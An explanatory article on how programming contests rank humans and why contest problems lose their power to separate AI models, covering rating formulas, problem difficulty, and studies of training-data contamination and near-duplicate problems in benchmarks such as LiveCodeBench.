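# Competitive Programming as a Measure of AI: Why Contest Problems Stopped Separating Machines from the Best Humans

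## How programming contests rank people and what a good problem does

Competitive programming is a mind sport in which people write programs that solve algorithmic problems within limits on time and memory. An automated judge runs each program on tests that the contestants cannot see. The sport began with a university competition in 1970. Much of it now takes place on websites that hold contests every week or so and keep a running rating for each participant, as chess federations do. Recruiters from software companies watch the standings.

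AI researchers used the same contests to measure machine reasoning. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, entered a DeepMind system in ten simulated contests, where it finished on average slightly below the middle of the field. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reported that an Nvidia system had outscored the best human on the problems of the world championship for school pupils. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how the contests work, and in particular what makes a problem useful.

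### One problem from start to finish

Li and colleagues reprint a problem called "Backspace" from Codeforces, the largest contest site. It gives two strings of letters, s and t. A person types s one character at a time, but may press the Backspace key in place of any character. Backspace deletes the last letter on the line, or does nothing if the line is empty. The program must decide whether the person can end up with t. In the sample cases, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". The input may hold up to 100,000 pairs of strings, with at most 200,000 letters in total, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory to process all of it.

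Much of the difficulty comes from those limits. The obvious program tries every combination of typing and deleting, about a trillion for a string of only 40 letters. A fast solution reads both strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program moves back one place in each string. If they differ, the person must have pressed Backspace in place of the last letter of s, which also removed a letter typed earlier, so the program drops two letters from s and compares again. If all of t is matched, the answer is yes, because the person could have pressed Backspace in place of each letter left in s, which does nothing on an empty line. If s runs out first, the answer is no. The program handles each letter once, so the largest input takes a fraction of a second.

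The contestant sends this program to a server, which runs it on the hidden tests and returns a verdict. The obvious program would get "time-limit exceeded". A program that dropped one letter instead of two would get "wrong answer", since it would report that "ababa" can become "bb". Contestants usually don't learn exactly why their program failed.

An "accepted" verdict is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Li and colleagues found that in earlier public collections of contest problems, which had too few tests, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed were wrong. They generated extra tests and reduced this to 4%.

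### The main contests and their scoring

The oldest and largest contest for university students is the International Collegiate Programming Contest, or ICPC. The ICPC counted 60,948 students from 3,148 institutions in its regional rounds for the 2026 contest year. Teams of three share one computer for five hours and face ten or more problems. A team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every test. The team that solves the most problems wins, and ties go to the team with the lowest total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to its accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every rejected attempt before it.

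On November 29, 2026, an Oxford team placed fourth of 139 in the northwestern European regional contest, solving 10 of 12 problems with a total time of 1,235 minutes (University of Oxford Department of Computer Science, 2026, *Oxford team takes gold medal in the Northwestern European Regional Programming Contest*). The total is so long because the time for each problem is counted from the start of the contest. A team that solves its last problem after four hours adds 240 minutes for that problem alone.

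School pupils compete as individuals in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The 2026 event in Tashkent drew nearly 400 contestants from over 90 countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Under the IOI rules, contestants get three tasks and five hours on each of two days. Each task is worth 100 points, which the organizers divide among subtasks, so a slow or partly correct program can still earn points. If "Backspace" were an IOI task, one subtask might limit strings to 15 letters, and the program that tries everything would earn the points for that subtask.

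A program's score on a subtask is normally set by its worst result on any test, so failing one test can lose all of the subtask's points. Each contestant can make up to 50 submissions per task, and the best score on each subtask counts. A contestant whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second earns 0 and 40, finishes with 70. The human winner in 2026 scored 498.27 out of 600.

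Codeforces holds rounds of two to three hours that anyone can enter. In its standard format each problem starts with a fixed number of points and loses value every minute. The user djm03178, in a tutorial on the site, gives the score for a problem worth x points, solved at minute t of a contest lasting d minutes after w wrong attempts, as the larger of 0.3x and

x − ⌊120xt / (250d)⌋ − 50w

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. In a two-hour round, a contestant who solves a 1,000-point problem at minute 30 after one wrong attempt gets 1,000 − 120 − 50 = 830 points. During the round the server runs only a subset of the tests, and the full set comes afterwards, so a solution that looked safe can still fail. Contestants can also earn points by finding an input that breaks somebody else's program. Rounds for weaker contestants drop the points and follow the ICPC's rule, with a penalty of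 10 minutes instead of 20.

AtCoder, a Japanese site, also gives points by problem, with more for harder ones. All these formats reward speed to some degree except the IOI's, where points count the same whenever they are earned.

### Ratings, and which problems separate people

A bare count of solved problems says little about skill. As *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) points out, it treats a trivial problem and one that challenges the best human competitors as equal. Codeforces deals with this by putting people and problems on a single scale of strength. A problem's rating is the rating of a contestant who would have an even chance of solving it in a typical round. For everyone else the chance follows a curve from chess, which *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, writes out in this form:

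P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem rating − solver rating) / 400))

According to Codeforces, a solver rated 200 points above a problem succeeds about 75% of the time, and one rated 400 points above it succeeds about 90% of the time. Arpad Elo, who devised the chess formula, chose this scale for convenience. Course notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), explain that the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, so Elo made a 200-point lead mean roughly a three-in-four chance of winning.

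Codeforces rates contestants by comparing where they finish with where their ratings predicted they would. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015), by the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, explains the method. A contestant's expected place is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other entrant will beat them. Before one round, the top-rated contestant, at 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, and another, at 3029, had one of about 10.7. After the round, the system takes the geometric mean of the contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have predicted that place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway towards it. For example, someone who was expected to finish 100th but finishes 25th moves halfway to the rating of someone expected to finish 50th. A small correction then keeps ratings from inflating across the site.

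AI developers rate their models on the same scale as human contestants by comparing the models' submissions with the contest standings. The rating depends heavily on which contests they choose. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2070 for one model in one division of Codeforces and 948 in another.

The formula also shows which problems are worth setting. Suppose two very strong solvers, rated 3000 and 3600, attempt problems of different ratings.

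| Problem rating | Solver rated 3000 succeeds | Solver rated 3600 succeeds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 |
| 3300 | 15% | 85% | 70 |
| 4500 | 0.02% | 0.6% | under 1 |

On ten problems rated 2400, these two solvers would solve about 9.7 and 10 on average, so the number solved would barely separate them, though their speed might. On ten problems rated 3300, they would solve about 1.5 and 8.5. Problems rated 4500 would be too hard to separate them, because both would almost always fail.

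The discriminating power of a problem or test is how well it separates solvers of different ability, and it depends on which solvers are being compared. The 2400 problem that doesn't separate these two works very well for a solver rated 2100 and one rated 2700, whose chances of solving it are again 15% and 85%. Under the formula, the gap between any two solvers' chances is widest on a problem rated exactly halfway between them.

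Contest organizers choose problems of varying difficulty to separate participants by skill. AtCoder's *Changes to ARC in 2026*, a guide to one of its regular contest series, defines a 400-point problem as one that about half of the participants rated 800 to 1199 should solve. About half of those rated 2400 to 2799 should solve an 800-point problem. A standard contest in the series has five or six problems across that range. The organizers aim for roughly 5 to 20 rated participants to solve everything. If hundreds did, the top ranks would depend on speed, and if nobody came close, the hardest problem would not help rank anyone.

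### Why contest problems suit automation

A contest problem is guaranteed to have been solved already, which is true of few problems in working life. The judges of the ICPC finals solve every problem before the contest, in at least two of three groups of programming languages. The IOI sets its time and memory limits generously, for example at double what the expected solution needs. A contestant therefore knows that a fairly short program can solve the problem within the limits, and that the setters think a person can find it in a few hours. The problem statement contains everything needed, and there is no client to consult or old code to work around.

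A computer can also check a candidate program against a set of tests in seconds, without an expert, so an AI system can write many programs and discard most of them. For each problem, AlphaCode generated a large number of programs, discarded those that failed the sample cases in the statement, grouped the rest by behavior, and submitted at most ten.

Old problems stay online, along with many contestants' accepted programs and usually an editorial, the official written explanation of the solution. Zheng and colleagues collected 571 Codeforces problems from contests held between February and September 2025 and found official solutions for 536 of them. Codeforces does not release its official tests in full, so researchers often have to generate their own.

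The archive and the automatic checking together make good training material. Ficek and colleagues gathered 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and packaged each with its tests and reference solutions. They used most of these problems to train their models on worked solutions written by another AI model. For a smaller model they added reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets a numerical reward for what works. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a computer ran each program and gave it a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise, with no human grading.

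The arithmetic in the table above also applies to this kind of training. The method compares the 16 attempts with one another, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all of them succeed or all of them fail. A good training problem, like a good contest problem, is near the limit of what the solver can do.

### Difficulty and familiarity

Difficulty here means how hard a problem is for solvers who have not seen it or a very similar one before. Organizers usually estimate it from how many contestants solved the problem during the contest, and the estimate can be far off. *Setting problem difficulties*, a post by a Codeforces user, describes a round for weaker contestants whose last problem was rated 2600. That rating means a person rated 2600 should solve the problem half the time, but people with that rating who took part unofficially finished the entire round in about an hour. Few of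 the official contestants were strong enough to reach the last problem, which probably pushed its rating up. AtCoder admits that an absolute measure of difficulty is hard to design and that solve rates depend partly on the other problems in the set.

Problem ratings reflect what people find hard, and a model's strengths can be different. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that an Nvidia model performed above the 2600 level in one Codeforces round and solved nothing in another, even with eight attempts at each problem. The model sometimes solved very difficult problems while failing to solve relatively easy ones in the same contest.

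Familiarity is how closely a problem resembles problems and solutions that a particular solver has already seen, so it grows with practice. Human contestants routinely rely on it. Li and colleagues note that competitors can draw on solutions to earlier contests, by remembering them or looking them up. The ICPC lets each team use printed copies of its own reference notes, though the IOI forbids books and notes. To limit familiarity, setters write new problems for every contest. This works reasonably well for human contestants, since none of them has seen the problems beforehand. It works less well for testing AI if researchers use the problems months later, when the problems and their solutions have already been online for some time.

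Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It is the most direct way for a test problem to be familiar to a model, but a newly written problem can also be familiar if it nearly duplicates an old one.

A problem's difficulty and its familiarity to the solver vary independently. The six tasks of IOI 2025 were hard even for strong human contestants. A gold medal, which goes to roughly the top twelfth of a field of contestants already selected by their countries, required 438.3 out of 600 points. For a model that had trained on those tasks and their solutions, they would be hard but familiar. To use the tasks as a test, Ficek and colleagues removed them from the training data and searched the rest for duplicates.

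"Backspace" was the opposite case on the day of its contest, easy for a strong solver but unfamiliar. Its rating is 1500, so a solver rated 2400 would have a better than 99% chance of solving it, but none of the contestants had seen it before. Today it is in a public archive and in a widely read paper, with a program that solves it printed on the next page. Its difficulty has not changed, but it would be familiar to a model trained on that paper.

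### Two ways to lose discriminating power

The rating formula is based on the assumption that only the problem's rating and the solver's rating matter. That assumption fails when a solver remembers the solution. If a weak model and a strong one have both memorized the solution to a problem rated 3300, both will pass, and the result won't show which is stronger.

A test can also stop separating solvers because they are too strong for it, even when the rating formula works as intended. Suppose two solvers have ratings of 4500 and 5100, well above the best humans. On a new problem rated 3300, unlike anything either has seen, their chances of success are 99.9% and 99.997%, so the problem cannot separate them.

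Familiarity with the problems and greater capability can produce the same scoreboard, with nearly every problem solved, but they require different fixes. If familiarity is the cause, organizers or researchers can spread the scores out again by writing new problems of the same difficulty. This won't work if the cause is capability. Setters would then need harder problems, but a person must still be able to solve a contest problem in an afternoon, which limits how hard they can make it.

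Fresh problems therefore also help show whether a model's high score rests on memory or ability. If it rests on memory, it should fall when the model is tested on problems published after its training data ended. The comparison is fair only if the old and new problems are about equally hard, which takes some care to arrange because difficulty estimates are rough. A strong model may also have seen some of the test, so it matters how much the score falls, and not only whether it does.

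## Codeforces problems from before and after GPT-4's training data ended

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and said that its training data ended in September 2021. Codeforces had been publishing problems since 2010 and continued to do so after that cutoff. Researchers therefore had thousands of problems that might have been in GPT-4's training data, and more than a thousand that probably were not.

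Horace He, a machine learning engineer, made a first comparison that same month. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that the ten solved problems would all be the older ones would be 1 in 184,756.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported He's result in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) and found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before September 5, 2021, but none published after September 12. When they gave it the title of a problem, it replied with a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the link had to come from memory. GPT-4 did very poorly on OpenAI's own Codeforces test, which used recent problems, but would have scored much better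 on older ones.

### Comparing problems of equal difficulty

These tests were small and informal, but the idea behind them is sound. Economists call it a natural experiment. The end of OpenAI's data collection had nothing to do with the problems themselves, but it divided them into those that may have been in GPT-4's training data and those that probably weren't.

The old and new problems could easily differ in difficulty, though. Suppose a model with no memory of any problem solves 60% of easy problems and no hard ones. If half of the old problems are easy but only a fifth of the new ones are, it solves 30% of the old problems and 12% of the new ones. Comparing old and new problems of the same difficulty removes this misleading drop.

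In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems from 2010 to September 2021 with its results on problems from October 2021 to November 2023, within three bands of difficulty. Performance dropped sharply after September 2021 in all three bands and for every type of problem. They also tried training a model further on contest problems, asking for step-by-step reasoning and simplifying the problem statements, but none of this reliably helped with the new problems. A change in the mix of easy and hard problems can't easily explain a drop in every band, although the mix could still have changed within a wide band.

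### Does a problem's popularity matter?

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, used each problem's own difficulty rating instead of difficulty bands. To estimate how often each problem might have appeared in a model's training data, they counted mentions of its name or number in public code on GitHub. If GPT-4 was recalling solutions, it should do better on problems mentioned more often, but only among those from before the cutoff.

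Researchers tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 8,116 Codeforces problems, with one program per problem, and recorded the share of tests each program passed. They then used a regression to estimate how difficulty and GitHub mentions affected the odds of passing a test (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

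| Model and factor | Problems before the cutoff | Problems after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GitHub mentions | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GitHub mentions | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| GPT-4, difficulty | 0.084 (0.082 to 0.087) | 0.204 (0.183 to 0.228) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, difficulty | 0.115 (0.112 to 0.119) | 0.228 (0.202 to 0.257) |

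For GPT-4, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's mentions raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5% before the cutoff and did not raise them after it. The effect is small. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with a hundred times as many mentions has odds about 22% higher, which would turn a 50% chance of passing into 55%.

Popularity did not predict GPT-4's success on problems published after the cutoff, which is more informative than the size of the effect before it. If problems were popular because they were standard exercises, which any solver would find easier than their ratings suggest, popularity should have predicted success on the newer problems too.

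The evidence for GPT-3.5 Turbo is weaker because its two intervals overlap. In the conference version of the paper, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), Roberts and colleagues point out that only GPT-4's intervals are clearly separate. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the regression treats each test as an independent trial, but a program that fails one test often fails others for the same problem.

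Harder problems had lower pass rates both before and after the cutoff, as they do for human contestants, so the models were not relying on memory alone. Difficulty affected pass rates less after the cutoff, possibly because recall had helped most with easy problems, so losing it lowered pass rates most on those.

Roberts and colleagues ran the same comparison on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually have a single number as the answer. They asked the models for the number without having them write a program. GPT-4 solved some of the puzzles from before the cutoff, and its odds of a correct answer rose by 47.8% with each unit of GitHub popularity. No model solved any of the 70 or so newer puzzles. People normally write a program to find these answers, so a model that produces one without running code may well have memorized it. But because no model solved a puzzle from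 after the cutoff, the regression can't show whether popularity still mattered there.

Two checks that tested memory more directly did not support this explanation. The models were no better at reproducing the titles of popular problems than those of obscure ones, and they were worse at reproducing the topic labels that Codeforces attaches to popular problems. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people rarely copy these labels along with the problem.

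### Turning the comparison into a benchmark

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) made the before-and-after comparison a standing method for scoring models. They collected problems from contests on AtCoder, Codeforces and LeetCode and labeled each with its contest date. A model's score counts only problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not disclosed a cutoff. To compare several models fairly, researchers use problems that are new to all of them.

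The first versions had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, of which 267 came from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and only 9 from Codeforces. Jain and colleagues left out the hardest problems. GPT-4's Codeforces rating was 392, in the bottom 5% of contestants, so hard problems would have done almost nothing to distinguish the models of the time from one another. Each problem had about 17 tests on average. The main measure was pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single sampled answer, which they estimated from ten answers per problem.

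The dates also let them plot a model's score by month. A model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2023 had a pass@1 of about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, which matches its stated cutoff. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

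The same models' scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady from month to month, so a model doesn't necessarily benefit from a problem being online before the cutoff. The benefit probably also depends on how much of each site a developer collected and how often other people copied that site's problems.

### Were the newer problems harder?

A Codeforces problem's rating reflects how human contestants performed on it at the time. If contestants improve, a problem rated 1500 in 2023 could be harder than one rated 1500 in 2013, and neither difficulty bands nor a regression on ratings would reveal the change. The style of problems can also change. Roberts and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the mix of topics and difficulty ratings before and after September 2021, but the median sample input grew from 18 characters to 38, perhaps because more problems now put several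 cases into one input, as "Backspace" does.

Such slow changes in contestants and setters can't explain why GPT-4 went from regularly solving easy problems to solving none in the week between September 5 and September 12, 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how many problems they tried, but the larger study by Huang and colleagues found a drop in the same month.

LiveCodeBench is a better check because it tests many models on the same problems. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, so every problem in the set was new to it, and Jain and colleagues saw no drastic change in its scores from month to month. If the LeetCode problems from September 2023 had been much harder than those from May, GPT-4 Turbo's scores should have dropped too. The DeepSeek model's scores therefore fell sharply more because of its training than because of the problems.

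Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *Test of Time*. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithms would still solve them. On the reworded problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop in performance on problems published after their training cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the before-and-after signal is fragile because it depends on how a question is phrased.

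Their result still supports the original explanation of the drop. If newer problems had needed harder algorithms, they would have stayed harder after the rewording. The result is easier to explain as recall that depended on the familiar wording, although the rewording may also have made some statements clearer.

The fragility matters more when a test shows no drop. Zhang and colleagues took 40 scientific papers from the public training data of a small open model and tested the model with two kinds of questions about each. They then estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions copied from its summary, but for only 17.5% of the questions that another AI model wrote from the same papers. The model had trained on all 40 papers, so the lack of a drop in scores after the cutoff is weak evidence that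 a model hasn't seen the material.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

A flat line is also harder to interpret when the model is more capable. A model that can solve 95% of the problems without having seen them can gain at most five percentage points from memory, even if it has memorized every solution. The gap between scores on old and new problems measures how much a model benefits from recall, and for a strong model that benefit can be close to zero even when the test is badly contaminated.

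This may partly explain why *InteractBench* (2026), a test built on contest problems that at first hide some information from the program, found no cliff for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The way it plots scores would also soften a cliff, because each point is the average over all problems from a given year onward, and most points therefore mix old and new problems.

A more practical difficulty is that each new model has a later cutoff, so fewer new problems are left to test it on. Jain and colleagues foresaw this in 2024. They had already cut their set from 511 problems to 349 by dropping those from months that DeepSeek's models might have seen, and they estimated that a set of this size adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points of noise to a score. The math study *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that only 20% of its competition problems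 were newer than the cutoff of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and recommends using contests from the last three to six months.

LiveCodeBench itself is out of date. As of July 2026, its latest public release had 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. For a model with a later training cutoff, that release has no unseen problems, so its score can't separate familiarity from capability. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first on its *LiveCodeBench* page, with 90.52% as of September 1, 2026. It has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

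Few of the published results pass the original date rule. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of how AI progress varies across problems, used the results of 66 models on LiveCodeBench. The problem was newer than the model's release in only about 15% of the model-problem pairs. Restricting the analysis to those pairs adds another complication, because each model is then tested on problems from a different period, and the problems may have changed between periods.

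*CurveShift* counts from the release date, which is safer than counting from the stated cutoff. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after September 2021, and developers often continue to train a model on human feedback after collecting most of its data. Some also update a model after release without changing its name. Roberts and colleagues avoided such updates by using fixed versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from March 2023. If a study names only the product, readers can't tell which cutoff applies.

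Setters may also have recently begun to write problems that exploit AI weaknesses. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a test of fresh problems judged by olympiad medalists, suggests this possibility and reports sharp falls in three models' ratings over recent rounds. Such a problem could be harder for a model than an old one with the same human rating, and the model's score would then drop on new problems even if it had memorized none of the old ones. A problem's date also doesn't show whether it closely resembles an older one.

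Studies still use old problems, with varying care. Hossain, Tabassum and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ProS*, tested models on 166 problems from the ICPC World Finals of 2011 to 2024, and treated only the 2024 problems as unseen. They report that OpenAI's o1-mini solved 25% of the 2017 problems but 15.4% of the 2024 ones, and take this as a sign of contamination. But 2017 was its best year. It solved 16 of the 166 problems overall, or 9.6%, so it did better than its average on the unseen ones. The 2024 result is also based on only 13 problems, of which it solved two.

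*AlgoSkill* (2026), which proposes a way to make models better at designing algorithms, includes a "post-cutoff" test of 40 problems from after August 1, 2024. Only the oldest model in the study had a training cutoff before that date, so the newer models may have trained on the problems.

Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, say more openly that their scores reflect both retrieval and reasoning. They used 315 Codeforces problems from the collection that Li and colleagues assembled for AlphaCode, all older than the training cutoffs of the two models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 91.4% of the easy problems and 28.6% of the hard ones when they asked it to plan before writing code. They limited the length of its answers, which probably made it fail some problems, and ran at most three tests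 per problem, which probably let some wrong programs pass. The low score on hard problems still shows that having old problems and their solutions online did not make those problems easy for the model.

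## Near-duplicate problems in LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench's date rule excludes test problems that a model could have memorized, but the model may have seen an older problem with the same solution. *CPRet* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely recent LiveCodeBench problems resemble earlier contest problems. Models did better on problems that closely resembled older ones, and those problems were less effective at separating stronger models from weaker ones.

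### How problems repeat

Contestants often complain online when they recognize a problem, and Deng and colleagues used these complaints to find duplicates. They collected about 130,000 posts from Codeforces and 236,000 comments from Luogu, a Chinese programming site, then used keywords and a language model to narrow them to about 5,000. Experienced competitive programmers checked these and confirmed about 700 pairs of duplicate problems. The number of such discussions grew from two or three a year in the mid-2010s, when the data start, to 285 in the peak year.

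The study sorts the pairs into three grades. In an exact match, a program that solves one problem also passes the other unchanged. The Codeforces user truth (2024) reported in *Problem:992C is exact copy of a pre-existing problem* that the same code was accepted for both a problem from that day's round and a much older one. The user suspected that this was why so many people had solved the new problem. If so, the new problem's rating understates its difficulty for someone who hasn't seen the old one.

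Two problems are a near match if a program that solves one needs only small edits to solve the other, and someone unfamiliar with the second problem could make those edits. Deng and colleagues give an example involving trees, which are networks of points with no loops. In both problems, one from Codeforces and one from the Indian site CodeChef, the program must determine whether a single path can pass through every point on a given list without visiting any point twice. The CodeChef input contains several trees and the Codeforces input only one, so a programmer can convert one solution into the other by adding or removing code that repeats the steps for each tree.

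Two problems are a method match when they share the main idea but need different code. The user 0xEssam, in *why the author of today's div2-912 round use the same idea*, complained that a Codeforces problem shared its idea with one from four years earlier. Both problems ask for the best way to cut a list of numbers into consecutive blocks, where the sum of the first block counts once, the second twice, and so on. The older problem fixes the number of blocks and the newer one doesn't. The trick in both is to see that each cut adds the sum of everything to its right. For example, the list 2, −5, 4 is worth 1 without cuts, and a cut before the 4 raises this to 5. The solution to the newer problem makes every cut that adds a positive amount, while the solution to the older one makes a fixed number of the most valuable cuts. Neither program would pass the other problem's tests, but a contestant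 who remembers the trick has little left to work out.

Many repeats are accidents. In *I accidentally copied a CodeChef problem*, a Codeforces setter explains that the problem "Legs" turned out to match an existing one exactly, including the input limits. Commenters then found older versions of other problems in the round, and one thought that probably only one problem was new. Someone replied that setters can't go through every past problem to check that theirs is original.

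### Scoring the similarity of two problems

Deng and colleagues trained a model to do this checking. It converts a problem statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a direction in a space with many dimensions. The similarity of two problems is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way.

The model first learned to match about 38,000 problems with 2.9 million programs that solve them. It then trained on groups of three problem statements: a problem, a duplicate of it, and a different problem that looked similar. Writing s for similarity, the penalty for each group was

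max(0, s(problem, different problem) − s(problem, duplicate) + margin)

The penalty disappears only when the duplicate scores higher than the different problem by at least the margin. This trains the model to ignore the story in a problem statement and focus on what the solution requires. In some groups, a short summary of the same problem replaced the duplicate.

The scores are useful but imperfect. In a test, the model had to find the duplicates of 168 problems in a collection of about 10,900. For a problem with one duplicate, a search earns 100 for listing it first and 63 for listing it second. Overall, the original version scored 60 out of 100 and a later, larger one scored 74. Deng and colleagues also tried the model on a Chinese university contest from 2025 and found older counterparts for six of its 12 problems, four almost identical and two with the same approach.

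### Pass rates rise with similarity

The main analysis covers 388 LiveCodeBench problems published after September 1, 2024. For each one, Deng and colleagues found the highest similarity to any earlier problem in their collection of about 42,000 and compared it with the leaderboard models' average pass rate on that problem.

Pass rates rose steadily with similarity, from the lowest band (0.45 to 0.50) to the highest (0.85 to 0.90). The relationship was strongest for medium problems. Models solved few hard problems at any level of similarity, though they solved slightly more when similarity was high. They solved most easy problems at every level, and the trend line for those problems sloped slightly downward, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a few outliers. Their summary that similar problems are easier "regardless of difficulty" is therefore a little too strong.

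They then compared settings of o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that can use a low, medium or high amount of computation for reasoning. On unfamiliar problems, the high settings did much better than the low ones. The gap shrank as similarity rose, and nearly vanished at similarities between 0.80 and 0.90.

Average similarity barely varied with difficulty. The last column of this table is an estimate that assumes the similarity scores at each difficulty level follow a bell curve.

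| Difficulty | Mean similarity | Standard deviation | Estimated share above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.652 | 0.093 | 5.6% |
| Medium | 0.634 | 0.086 | 2.7% |
| Hard | 0.625 | 0.075 | 1.0% |

Easy and hard problems differ in mean similarity by only about a third of a standard deviation, so difficulty is a poor predictor of similarity. Deng and colleagues recommend treating similarity as a separate factor when building a test.

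### Why familiar problems narrow the gap

A simple model of recall can explain the shrinking gap. Suppose a solver remembers a working solution with probability r, and otherwise solves the problem from scratch with probability p. The chance of success is then

r + (1 − r)p

If two solvers have the same r, recall multiplies the gap between them by 1 − r.

| Chance of recall (r) | Weaker solver (p = 0.2) | Stronger solver (p = 0.6) | Gap |
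|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

When r is 0.8, the weaker solver looks almost as good as the stronger one. Telling them apart would take about 130 such problems, compared with about 10 unfamiliar ones for the same reliability.

It is reasonable to assume the same r for the different settings of o4-mini, because they are the same trained model with different amounts of reasoning and should have memorized similar solutions. Models with different training data may differ in r, which can widen the gap between their scores. For example, if the stronger solver in the table recalls 80% of the solutions and the weaker one 20%, they score 0.92 and 0.36.

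Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found a gap of this kind on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The training data of one open model, StarCoderBase, contained matching solutions to about a fifth of the exercises, compared with under 4% for another, Pythia. StarCoderBase outscored Pythia by 23.8 percentage points on the full set, and by 13.9 points after Riddell and colleagues removed, for each model, the exercises whose solutions closely resembled something in that model's training data.

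The simple model fits the results for hard problems less well. Recall adds r(1 − p) to the chance of success, so it should help most where p is low. If r is 0.5, recall adds 2.5 percentage points on an easy problem (p = 0.95), 25 on a medium one (p = 0.5), and 47.5 on a hard one (p = 0.05). This matches the pattern for easy and medium problems, but pass rates on hard problems rose only slightly with similarity. At the same similarity score, r is probably lower for hard problems, perhaps because knowing the general method still leaves much of the problem to work out.

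### Does familiarity cause the higher scores?

The correlation that Deng and colleagues found could have other causes. A problem that resembles many others may be a standard exercise, and so easier than other problems with the same difficulty label. LiveCodeBench has only three difficulty levels, so problems within a level can vary considerably in difficulty.

Problem difficulty could also explain the shrinking gap between settings. According to the estimates in the table of similarity scores, an easy problem is more than five times as likely as a hard one to score above 0.80. That top band would hold only about a dozen of the 388 problems, and easy ones would be overrepresented. Models would solve most of the easy ones from scratch in both settings, so the gap would close without any recall. Comparing the settings within each difficulty level would help to settle this, but the published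 comparison combines all three levels.

A better control is a model that was not trained on the older counterparts, and Riddell and colleagues had one for the Python exercises. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 exercises with matching solutions in its training data and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, whose training data had matches for only two of those 104, solved 11.5% of them and 19.6% of the whole set, so the 104 exercises were not simply easier.

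In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on near-duplicates raises benchmark scores. They trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on rewritten versions of half of the MBPP exercises, and its accuracy on the originals of that half rose from about 46% to 55%. Training it instead on texts with similar embeddings that were not duplicates raised its accuracy on the exercises by only about two points, within the margin of error. Duplicates had a larger effect on a set of murder mysteries, where accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, but barely helped with logic puzzles.

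Accuracy also rose to about 54% on the other half of the MBPP exercises, though the added training data contained no duplicates of them. Some of the benefit therefore came from practice with that type of exercise, an effect the recall model leaves out.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo's training data for duplicates of 468 Codeforces problems, though they did not repeat the training experiment with contest problems. They counted a text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, and had another AI model judge each candidate. About 76% of the problems had at least one duplicate. This is probably an underestimate, because they searched only 1% of the data from the first stage of training and the judge missed some duplicates. Developers' usual filters look mainly for matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

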